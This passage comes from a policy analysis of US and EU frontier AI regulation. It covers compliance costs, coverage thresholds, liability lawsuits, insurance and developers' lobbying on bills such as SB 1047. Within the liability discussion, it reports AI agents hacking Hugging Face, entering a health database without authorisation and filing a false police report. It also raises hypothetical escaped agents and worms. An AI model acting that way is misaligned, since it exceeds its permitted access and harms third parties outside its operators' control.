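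Other estimates give much higher percentages, but they concern smaller products. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU's Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Germany's statistical office put the cost for a high-risk system at roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. For a model that costs $1 billion, 17% would be $170 million, more than a hundred times The Future Society's figure.

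The table adds up the high estimates for a developer that releases one frontier model a year. The $5 million for an outside audit is an assumption, about ten times what The Future Society allowed for external evaluations. The table counts the state paperwork once because the three state laws are "substantially harmonized" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | High estimate per year | Share of a $1 billion training cost | Share of $501 million revenue |
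|---|---|---|---|
| State paperwork | $0.8 million | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| EU evaluations and documentation | $1.5 million | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Outside audit (assumed) | $5 million | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Total | $7.3 million | 0.7% | 1.5% |

On these figures, complying with the present rules would cost about $7.3 million, roughly a seventh of the $50 million assumed in the earlier examples. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the conclusion, because training costs so much more. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. *Certified Safe* (2024) cited a projection of $10 billion by 2032 and argued that costs this high rule out an industry with many firms. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years,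 so $7.3 million would be at most about 0.2% of its average annual spending on AI.

In the New York State Senate's *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible* (2025), the sponsors of the RAISE Act argued that developers had shown they could comply with such rules, since dozens had signed the EU's code of practice. The signatures are fair evidence that large companies find the rules affordable, but weaker evidence about small ones, because the most expensive duties apply only to the most capable models and many of the smaller signatories probably don't have one.

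These estimates leave out delay. None of the three state laws makes a developer wait for an official's permission to release a model, but a law that did could cost a developer far more than the compliance work itself. A newcomer whose first model would bring in $40 million a month would lose $120 million if it had to wait three months. That is sixteen times the total in the table, and the company would still have to pay its staff. The same wait would hurt an established developer less, because it could keep selling its previous model and would lose only the extra sales that the new one would have brought.

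### Whom the thresholds reach

American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* warned that the RAISE Act would "crush small startups with compliance burdens". The bill that Rinehart examined already targeted models that cost at least $100 million to train, though it also covered some models built on top of them. New York has since adopted California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so the warning does not fit the current law.

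A start-up with little revenue can still fall under the main duties. California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which may include major investors, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A laboratory with $5 million in sales might therefore have the same duties as Google if a large technology company backs it, though it could presumably afford to comply.

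Khan described audits and pre-release evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches when it tries to enter the frontier tier, and said their effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. A company with $499 million in revenue that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit would need about $37 million in extra sales to cover $7.3 million of these costs. If its revenue is doubling every year, its sales will grow by more than ten times that much in the next year, so the cost should not keep it out.

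A company that grows slowly might prefer to stay just below the size at which stricter rules apply. Trebbi and colleagues cite research, mostly from Europe, in which rules that tighten with size leave an economy with too many small firms and too few mid-sized ones. Frontier developers do get some warning. California's threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. In Illinois, a company that crosses the threshold after the audit duty begins in 2028 will have 90 days before the duty applies to it, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026).

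The FRONTIER Act would impose compliance costs earlier, once a company has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI in 36 months. For a company that barely qualifies, $7.3 million in compliance costs is nearly 15% of a year's revenue but only about 2% of a year's AI spending. The share of AI spending is the better measure of the burden, because investors pay most of such a company's bills.

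As Ball warned, thresholds based on training computation cover more companies over time even if nobody changes the law. If training a model with 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the same training will cost about $17 million in five years. Many more companies could then cross the threshold, though their models might be far behind the frontier.

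The number of models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations has grown quickly. The Future Society counted two at the end of 2023. By early 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 30, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Larger budgets probably explain much of that growth, but reaching the threshold was never expensive by frontier standards. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost at tens of millions of euros.

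Cheaper training matters more in Europe than in the United States, because the EU's threshold has no revenue test. But Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers* notes that the Commission can update the threshold, and that a developer that crosses it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. In the American states, cheaper training would mostly bring small companies under the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer.

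Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggested covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, with no computing threshold. They argued that a computing threshold tempts developers to keep their models just below it. Regulators might respond by investigating how each company trains its models, which would add costs without improving safety. A spending test avoids these problems and covers only companies that can easily pay for compliance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses requiring developers to submit a structured argument that a model is safe, and likewise treats their ability to absorb the cost as a condition for such a rule.

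### Open-weight developers

Companies that publish their models' weights cannot meet some duties, however much they spend. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot see what they ask it, stop a criminal from using it or switch it off.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to have "full shutdown capabilities" before they began training a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If that duty covered copies on other people's computers, no company could meet it and still publish its weights. SB 53 has no such requirement, and Latham & Watkins notes that it does not make developers liable for downstream harm. An open-weight developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a safety framework, describing its tests and reporting the incidents it hears about, though it will hear about fewer than a developer that runs its model on its own servers.

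The FRONTIER Act would also cover open releases. Its text in the U.S. House of Representatives counts a model as deployed once a developer makes it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing a report with each model would be no harder for an open-weight developer than for anyone else. The bill's power to suspend a model is more of a worry, because a developer could stop offering downloads but could not recall copies people already had. Unless the law makes clear that ending downloads is enough, the threat of fines of $10 million a day might persuade some companies to keep their weights private.

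The EU exempts open-source developers from some duties, and guidelines from the European Commission (2025) cover the public release of weights and of information about a model's architecture and use. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption, so the most capable open models face much the same rules as closed ones.

How audits should treat open-weight models is still unsettled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) focuses on closed models and acknowledges that open ones raise different problems. An auditor can study an open model's inner workings without the developer's permission, which should make part of the audit cheaper. But testing the developer's safeguards provides less assurance when users can remove them.

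The enacted state laws therefore give little support to the fear that regulation would outlaw open models. A small company that publishes a frontier model is exempt from most of the laws' requirements, and a large company such as Meta can comply without changing how it releases its models.

### Rules that could keep competitors out

Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents cost too little to exclude any company that can afford to train a frontier model. The same is probably true of the yearly audit that Illinois requires. Much stricter audit requirements could become a barrier. The two highest levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* would require continuous monitoring and ways to prove that a company has no hidden models, and the technology for this is not ready. If a legislature made these levels compulsory when only the largest developers had built the necessary tools,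 smaller competitors might be unable to comply. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the companies closest to the state of the art try these levels first, which would reduce that risk.

Licensing and pre-release approval are much more likely to exclude competitors, because an official can refuse an applicant or keep it waiting. *Certified Safe* points out that reviews should be quick while only a few companies train frontier models. They would slow down as newcomers joined the queue. A firm deadline limits the harm. Under OpenAI's blueprint, for example, a developer could release its model if the evaluator ran out of time. Khan also suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, the government might run the assessments itself more quickly and independently than private firms could. If the government also paid for the assessments, newcomers would still have to wait, but they wouldn't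 be charged.

Liability for what users do with a model could keep open-weight developers in particular out of frontier AI. Suppose two developers each face a 1% yearly chance that a criminal uses their model to do $400 million of damage, which the developer would have to pay for. Each has an expected loss of $4 million a year. One sells access to its model, so it can spend $1 million on monitoring that halves the risk and recover the remaining cost from its customers. The other gives its weights away, so it has no customers to charge and cannot monitor how people use the model, and its risk may grow with every download.

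## How much legal liability do developers face?

A liability shield is worth little to a developer if victims could rarely win in court anyway. By late 2026 the largest developers faced dozens of lawsuits, and one had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, but hardly any of the suits concerned the kind of catastrophe that frontier safety laws address.

### Deaths and violence

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbots, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

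This matters because people injured by a defective product can often win by showing that its design was unsafe, without proving that the company was careless. In 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung) reported that most courts seemed to treat software as a product only when it was part of a physical one. But the Florida ruling does not bind other courts, and it did not hold that AI output in general is a product. The parties settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court will review it.

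In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and that OpenAI had released the model without enough testing. In November OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had urged him many times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

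Many similar suits followed. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law brought four against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, having already helped to file a dozen in California's courts (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The state's courts have consolidated many of the earlier suits into a single proceeding. Later in October another family sued over medical advice, also bringing product liability claims (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

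Some of the plaintiffs are suing over someone else's use of the product. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argues that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In one woman's case, it said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The hospitals in the hacking example would face the same arguments, so a ruling on those arguments could also affect catastrophe claims.

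### Copyright

The $1.5 billion settlement was over copyright, not safety. A group of authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that training a model on the books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. Anthropic settled that September, agreeing to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works.

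A jury could have awarded far more than the settlement. US copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work without proof of financial loss, though the highest figure applies only to wilful infringement. For 480,000 works, that comes to between $360 million and $72 billion.

Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company can easily afford the rest. It has about $131 billion in cash, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and the whole settlement is little more than 1% of that.

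### Consumer protection

On the same day as Tech Justice Law's suits, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate suits against OpenAI with much the same text. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products, particularly to parents. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

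A state that sues for deception does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. It can also seek a penalty for each violation, up to $2,500 under California's unfair competition law. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, it could in theory impose $2.5 billion in penalties, although judges have wide discretion to order far less.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena is only a demand for evidence. Even if the FTC finds deception, it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence.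 It can, however, get an order governing the company's future conduct and seek heavy penalties for violating it.

### Attacks by AI agents

The newest suits concern AI agents that hacked other organisations' computers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The group says that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

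California's computer crime law applies to anyone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission, and OpenAI can answer that nobody there knew what the agents were doing. LASST relies on another California statute, in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). But barring that defence does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design would address this gap by having a jury presume that an AI system had knowledge if it would infer knowledge from the same conduct by a human. LASST may also struggle to show that it has a right to sue, because the agents did not break into its computers.

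In November, Public Citizen and three other groups drew up a complaint against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several of the companies were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. Its examples include agents' unauthorised entry into an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want an injunction, which would change how the companies test their models but would not compensate victims.

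California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his complaint, he argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents it would rather keep private, so a shield that ended such cases early would protect a developer from disclosure as well as damages.

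None of these three complaints comes from an organisation whose systems the agents attacked. The victims may have lost too little to justify suing, or may prefer to settle privately with a company they do business with.

### Why a catastrophe claim would be hard to win

In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues described a scenario in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable for negligence under existing law, as could a developer that enabled a criminal to write the worm by releasing a model without safeguards. However, a victim would face several obstacles, and more if a criminal was involved.

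The hospitals in the hacking example would first have to find out which model the gang used, then prove that better safeguards would have prevented the attack. The developer could argue that the gang would have switched to another model, an argument that becomes stronger as more companies release models with similar abilities.

The gang's crime creates another difficulty. Courts used to treat a criminal's act as breaking the chain between a careless company and the victim, but van der Merwe and colleagues found that most now ask whether the company could have foreseen it. Developers have made foreseeability easier to prove by warning of such crimes themselves. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But courts can apply foreseeability flexibly, and some have protected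 gun makers from suits over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society.

A court could also decide that the developer owed the hospitals no duty of care. Companies ordinarily owe this duty to anyone they foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage, including strangers, but courts are much less willing to make one party responsible for controlling another. Judges have also sometimes limited liability for very large harms because they considered "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. Such limits would help a developer most in the worst disasters.

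Even if the hospitals proved all this, they might recover only a fraction of their $400 million. In negligence cases, American courts generally don't compensate strangers for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. In 2019, the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover the income they lost when residents moved away. Suppose $60 million of the hospitals' loss is ruined equipment, and the rest is income they lost because staff could not open patients' records. The hospitals might collect only the $60 million, unless they persuaded the court that corrupted data is damaged property. Patients injured by the shutdown could bring their own claims.

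Section 230, the law that shields websites from suits over users' posts, is a less serious obstacle. It covers information from "another information content provider", whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that the law would not cover AI-generated content. Stan (2026) reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts had rejected the defence for chatbots. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the point, and a developer might still try the defence if its model only repeated or summarised someone else's text.

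Victims would not have to prove negligence if courts treated frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought this conceivable, since very few companies develop it and the harm could be unusually large. But they noted that courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and usually don't apply strict liability once a dangerous object has left the maker's control.

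Together, the obstacles can make a reasonable claim a long shot. Suppose the hospitals have a 50% chance of tracing the attack to the model, then a 50% chance of persuading a court that the developer owed them a duty despite the gang's crime. If they get that far, they have a 50% chance of proving negligence and an 80% chance of proving that it made the difference. Their overall chance is

*0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%*

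The shield in the earlier example was worth $120 million a year because it cut victims' chance of winning from 50% to 10%. If victims already have only a 10% chance under existing law, a shield that cuts it by the same proportion, to 2%, is worth only $24 million a year.

Victims would find it much easier to sue a developer over a disaster caused by its own escaped agents than over one caused by criminals misusing its models. The developer would have records of what its agents did, and there would be no criminal customer to blame. The rule on economic loss would still apply, but most of the other obstacles would be lower, so developers have more to fear from such claims.

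### What insurers have done

Insurers have begun to withdraw cover for AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. By July insurers appeared to be preparing to use such exclusions widely, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). In November *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies.

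Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market with no clear standard, in which this silence could lead to disputes over who pays. But Munich Re has insured companies against underperforming AI systems since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to back a similar product in 2025. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen of CSIS, who wants insurance to speed up AI adoption, proposed four government measures to build a larger market for AI insurance.

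Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI. Developers are harder to insure, because one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and creating a captive, an insurance company that it would own. Self-insurance spreads the cost of claims over time, but the developer still bears all of it.

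Anthropic told investors that its insurance might not provide "sufficient coverage" for the scale of harm AI could cause, and that perhaps no single insurer could (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned of large and unpredictable claims if its agents cause harm while acting for users (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*). Companies list such risks partly so that shareholders can't later accuse them of hiding anything, which makes these warnings weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a disaster is. Sellers adds that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Protection from negligence suits would probably leave these promises in place, because they are contracts.

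Insurers could refuse cover even if they expected small losses, so a refusal doesn't show that they expect enormous ones. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $100 million that year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than about $130 million, so it needs only a modest reserve.

If all 10,000 customers use the same model and one fault would harm them all, the insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It has to keep about $10 billion available, which costs $1 billion a year if its investors want an extra 10% a year for putting that money at risk. The insurer would have to charge about $1.1 billion a year to cover $100 million in expected claims, and few customers would pay that much.

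Insurers also lack a record of past losses to estimate the chance of a fault from, and they know less about a model than its developer does. Ordinary policies have excluded nuclear accidents for decades, although such accidents are rare. An insurer's refusal to cover a risk therefore shows that the risk is hard to price or could hit many customers at once, but not that it is large on average.

A low premium would not prove that AI is safe, because a liability insurer pays only when its client is legally liable. If victims of a $50 billion disaster had a 10% chance of winning in court, the insurer would expect to pay $5 billion per disaster on average, and its premium would not reflect the other $45 billion of harm.

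### European law

The European Union considered making AI lawsuits easier to win, then dropped the main proposal. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. It would also have let victims demand evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

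The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, a question that American courts have not settled. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes it too difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

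Under the directive, complying with safety regulations is a defence only if the law required the feature that made the product defective. Europe therefore regulates frontier AI without offering developers the compliance defence that some of them have sought in the United States.

But the directive covers a narrower range of victims and losses than American negligence law. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. A family could use it after a chatbot contributed to a suicide if they could show that the product was defective. The hospitals could not use it and would have to rely on each country's ordinary rules on fault. European courts also generally award lower damages than American juries, so easier claims in Europe need not cost a developer more.

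### Which claims would a developer most want limited?

Developers face frequent claims today, and they can afford to pay them. A catastrophe claim is hypothetical but could exceed the value of everything a developer owns. The table compares the two kinds of claim for an imaginary developer worth $100 billion.

| Claim | How often | Chance of liability | Payment if liable | Expected cost per year |
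|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 suits over users' deaths and injuries | Every year | 30% | $10 million each | $300 million |
| Attack on the hospitals | Once in 10 years | 10% | $400 million | $4 million |
| $50 billion disaster | Once in 100 years | 10% | $50 billion | $50 million |
| $500 billion disaster | Once in 1,000 years | 10% | $100 billion, all it has | $10 million |

On these figures, a developer that cared only about its average costs would most want protection from lawsuits by its own users. A liability shield that covered only catastrophes, like the one in Illinois's SB 3444, could save it at most $60 million a year, while halving the cost of users' suits would save $150 million.

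The comparison depends heavily on the chance of liability. If the developer's own escaped agents caused the disasters, and victims would win half the time, the costs in the last two rows would be $250 million and $50 million, as much as the users' suits. Averages also understate how much a company may fear a single huge judgment. It can treat 100 suits a year as a routine expense, but a $50 billion award would take half its wealth, and it could not insure against most of that loss. This risk matters more to a company that is about to sell shares to the public.

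The liability protections that legislators and researchers have proposed cover only part of this exposure. SB 3444 would not have blocked the suits over suicides, because none involves 100 victims. The RISE Act would have covered mistakes in professional work. Dean Ball's certificates could have stopped some suits over users' crimes, such as the Florida State shooting, but would have left developers liable for escaped agents. None of these plans would have protected Anthropic from the authors or OpenAI from the state attorneys general.

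The safety regulation developers are asking for is therefore poorly suited to reducing their present legal bills. SB 3444 fits much better with a wish to limit rare but ruinous claims. Protection from those claims might also be easier to get, because nobody has yet suffered the kind of harm that would lead to them, whereas parents who have lost a child can testify against a bill that would stop them from suing.

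## What developers have supported and opposed since 2023

The five explanations predict different lobbying records. A developer that wants to keep competitors out should support licensing and other rules with high fixed costs, and should object when a law exempts small companies. A developer that wants stability should accept a strict law as long as it is the same everywhere. A developer that wants protection from lawsuits should support bills that limit its liability and oppose those that add to it.

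A developer that wants its rivals to bear equal safety costs would probably support rules that also apply to it, even if they cover only one state. A developer trying to avoid stronger laws would probably support a rule only when a stricter one is close to passing, and would otherwise offer voluntary commitments.

The table shows where six developers stood on nine measures. "Silent" means that a company has no known public position of its own, though a trade group may have spoken for it.

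| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing (2023) | Proposed it | Asked for testing and audits | Preferred existing agencies | Silent | Supported it | Not yet founded |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Sought changes, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Elon Musk in favour |
| Freeze on state AI laws (2025) | Wanted narrower preemption | Opposed | In favour, through lobbyists | In favour, through lobbyists | In favour, through lobbyists | Silent |
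| California SB 53 (2025) | Asked for changes | Supported | Silent | Welcomed it once signed | Silent | Silent |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Supported once amended | Had doubts, then supported | Silent | Opposed, through a trade group | Silent | Silent |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Supported, then withdrew | Opposed | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Illinois SB 3261 (2026) | Silent | Supported | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
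| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Supported | Unclear | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Praised an earlier draft | Circulated its own draft | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Of the 54 entries, 25 show silence, and 24 of those belong to Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The record therefore tests the explanations much better for OpenAI and Anthropic than for the other four.

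### The licensing testimony of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain scale of capability, which could withdraw a licence from a developer that broke its safety standards. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licensing before the same subcommittee in September. Dario Amodei, who testified in July, asked for a system of testing and audits. Google told the Commerce Department in June that existing agencies should oversee AI in their own fields, with technical help from a central body, and that a "Department of AI" was unnecessary.

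*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies all six of the subcommittee's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. They had an early chance to define the problem for legislators, although the senators chose whom to invite.

Altman's licensing proposal is the best evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out, but he did not stick to it. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI was much larger and had more to gain from a barrier to entry, so if he had wanted to exclude competitors, we would expect him to have pressed harder for licensing. He may have changed his mind because a new administration disliked regulation, or because capable free models from China had made an American licence less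 valuable. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would let officials test a model before its release but not block the release.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 developers had to take sides on a detailed bill for the first time. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 that February, and California's Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

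The final text of California's *SB 1047* covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

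The shutdown duty alarmed open-weight developers, but amendments that summer removed most of the problem. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the amendments excluded modified copies outside the developer's control. The final text required developers to shut down only the models they controlled.

A developer still had to take reasonable care that other people's modified copies of its model did not cause a critical harm, unless someone had spent more than $10 million on modifying them. The Assembly's analysts doubted that any developer could guarantee this. They noted that extra training on about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) can begin to change a model's behaviour, while GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion. Someone could therefore make a safe model dangerous for far less than $10 million, and the original developer might be held responsible for the result.

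The state's Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the law and seek damages, including punitive damages. Fines applied only if the violation had harmed someone, damaged property, led to theft or created an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximum fine would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

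To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its safety protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. None of these factors was conclusive, so the bill contained no compliance defence. A savings clause also preserved victims' existing rights to sue.

### The changes Anthropic wanted

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly on 23 July that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed. It argued that the state should not decide in advance what a good safety protocol contains, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Under its proposal, developers would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it. A developer whose poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe would share liability, even if a criminal had also played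 a part.

Anthropic defended this liability by arguing that a developer can train a model to refuse to help plan a terrorist attack, whereas a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product to plan one. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final bill.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| No penalties before harm, except for dishonesty, having no protocol or ignoring it, or an imminent catastrophe | Mostly granted, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders before any harm |
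| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Granted |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Granted, but another state agency got some of its powers |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing and models | Granted |
| Drop identity checks on cloud-computing customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Refused |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower protections | Refused |

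On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended SB 1047's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It thought companies of its size could afford to comply. It would have preferred federal rules but doubted that Congress would act in time.

Anthropic asked for clearer liability for other people's crimes, which a developer that mainly wanted protection from lawsuits would not have done. But it offered liability in place of enforcement before harm occurs, and liability is a weak deterrent to disasters that cost more than the developer can pay. Its proposal would have left the state with little power over a careless company until after a catastrophe.

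The letters also show that Anthropic opposed giving officials rulemaking power in 2024, before its dispute with the Pentagon. It warned then that the Frontier Model Division might harm developers "depending on its opinions or political agenda". This weakens one defence of Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which is that the bill withheld rulemaking power because the company distrusted the Trump administration.

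### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He argued that weapons risks were a national security matter for federal experts to handle, that states would compete with Washington for those experts, and that companies might leave California. He wanted federal policies instead of "a patchwork of state laws".

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is largely true, because Kwon objected mainly to a state doing the regulating. His letter is only weak evidence that OpenAI wanted uniform rules. He named three federal bills that OpenAI supported, which would back a federal safety institute, share research computing and fund AI education. As Kwon described them, none would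 have put safety duties on developers, so OpenAI was not yet asking for a strict national law.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also objected that developers could be liable for how others used their technology, Government Technology reported. Google and Microsoft sent critical letters too.

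Musk, who had founded xAI the year before, said California should pass the bill, according to *Explainer-Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*. CalMatters (2024) reported that former OpenAI employees also supported it. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in high-risk settings. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not rule out a California-only law.

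The fight over SB 1047 is strong evidence against the explanation that developers favour regulation to exclude competitors. The bill required yearly audits, exempted models that were cheap to train and placed its heaviest burden on developers of open-weight models, such as Meta. If the explanation were right, OpenAI and Google, which sold access to closed models, should have welcomed that burden on Meta, but they opposed the bill too. Their opposition is not conclusive, because they might have wanted the barrier to competitors but objected more strongly to the liability.

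### The proposed freeze on state laws

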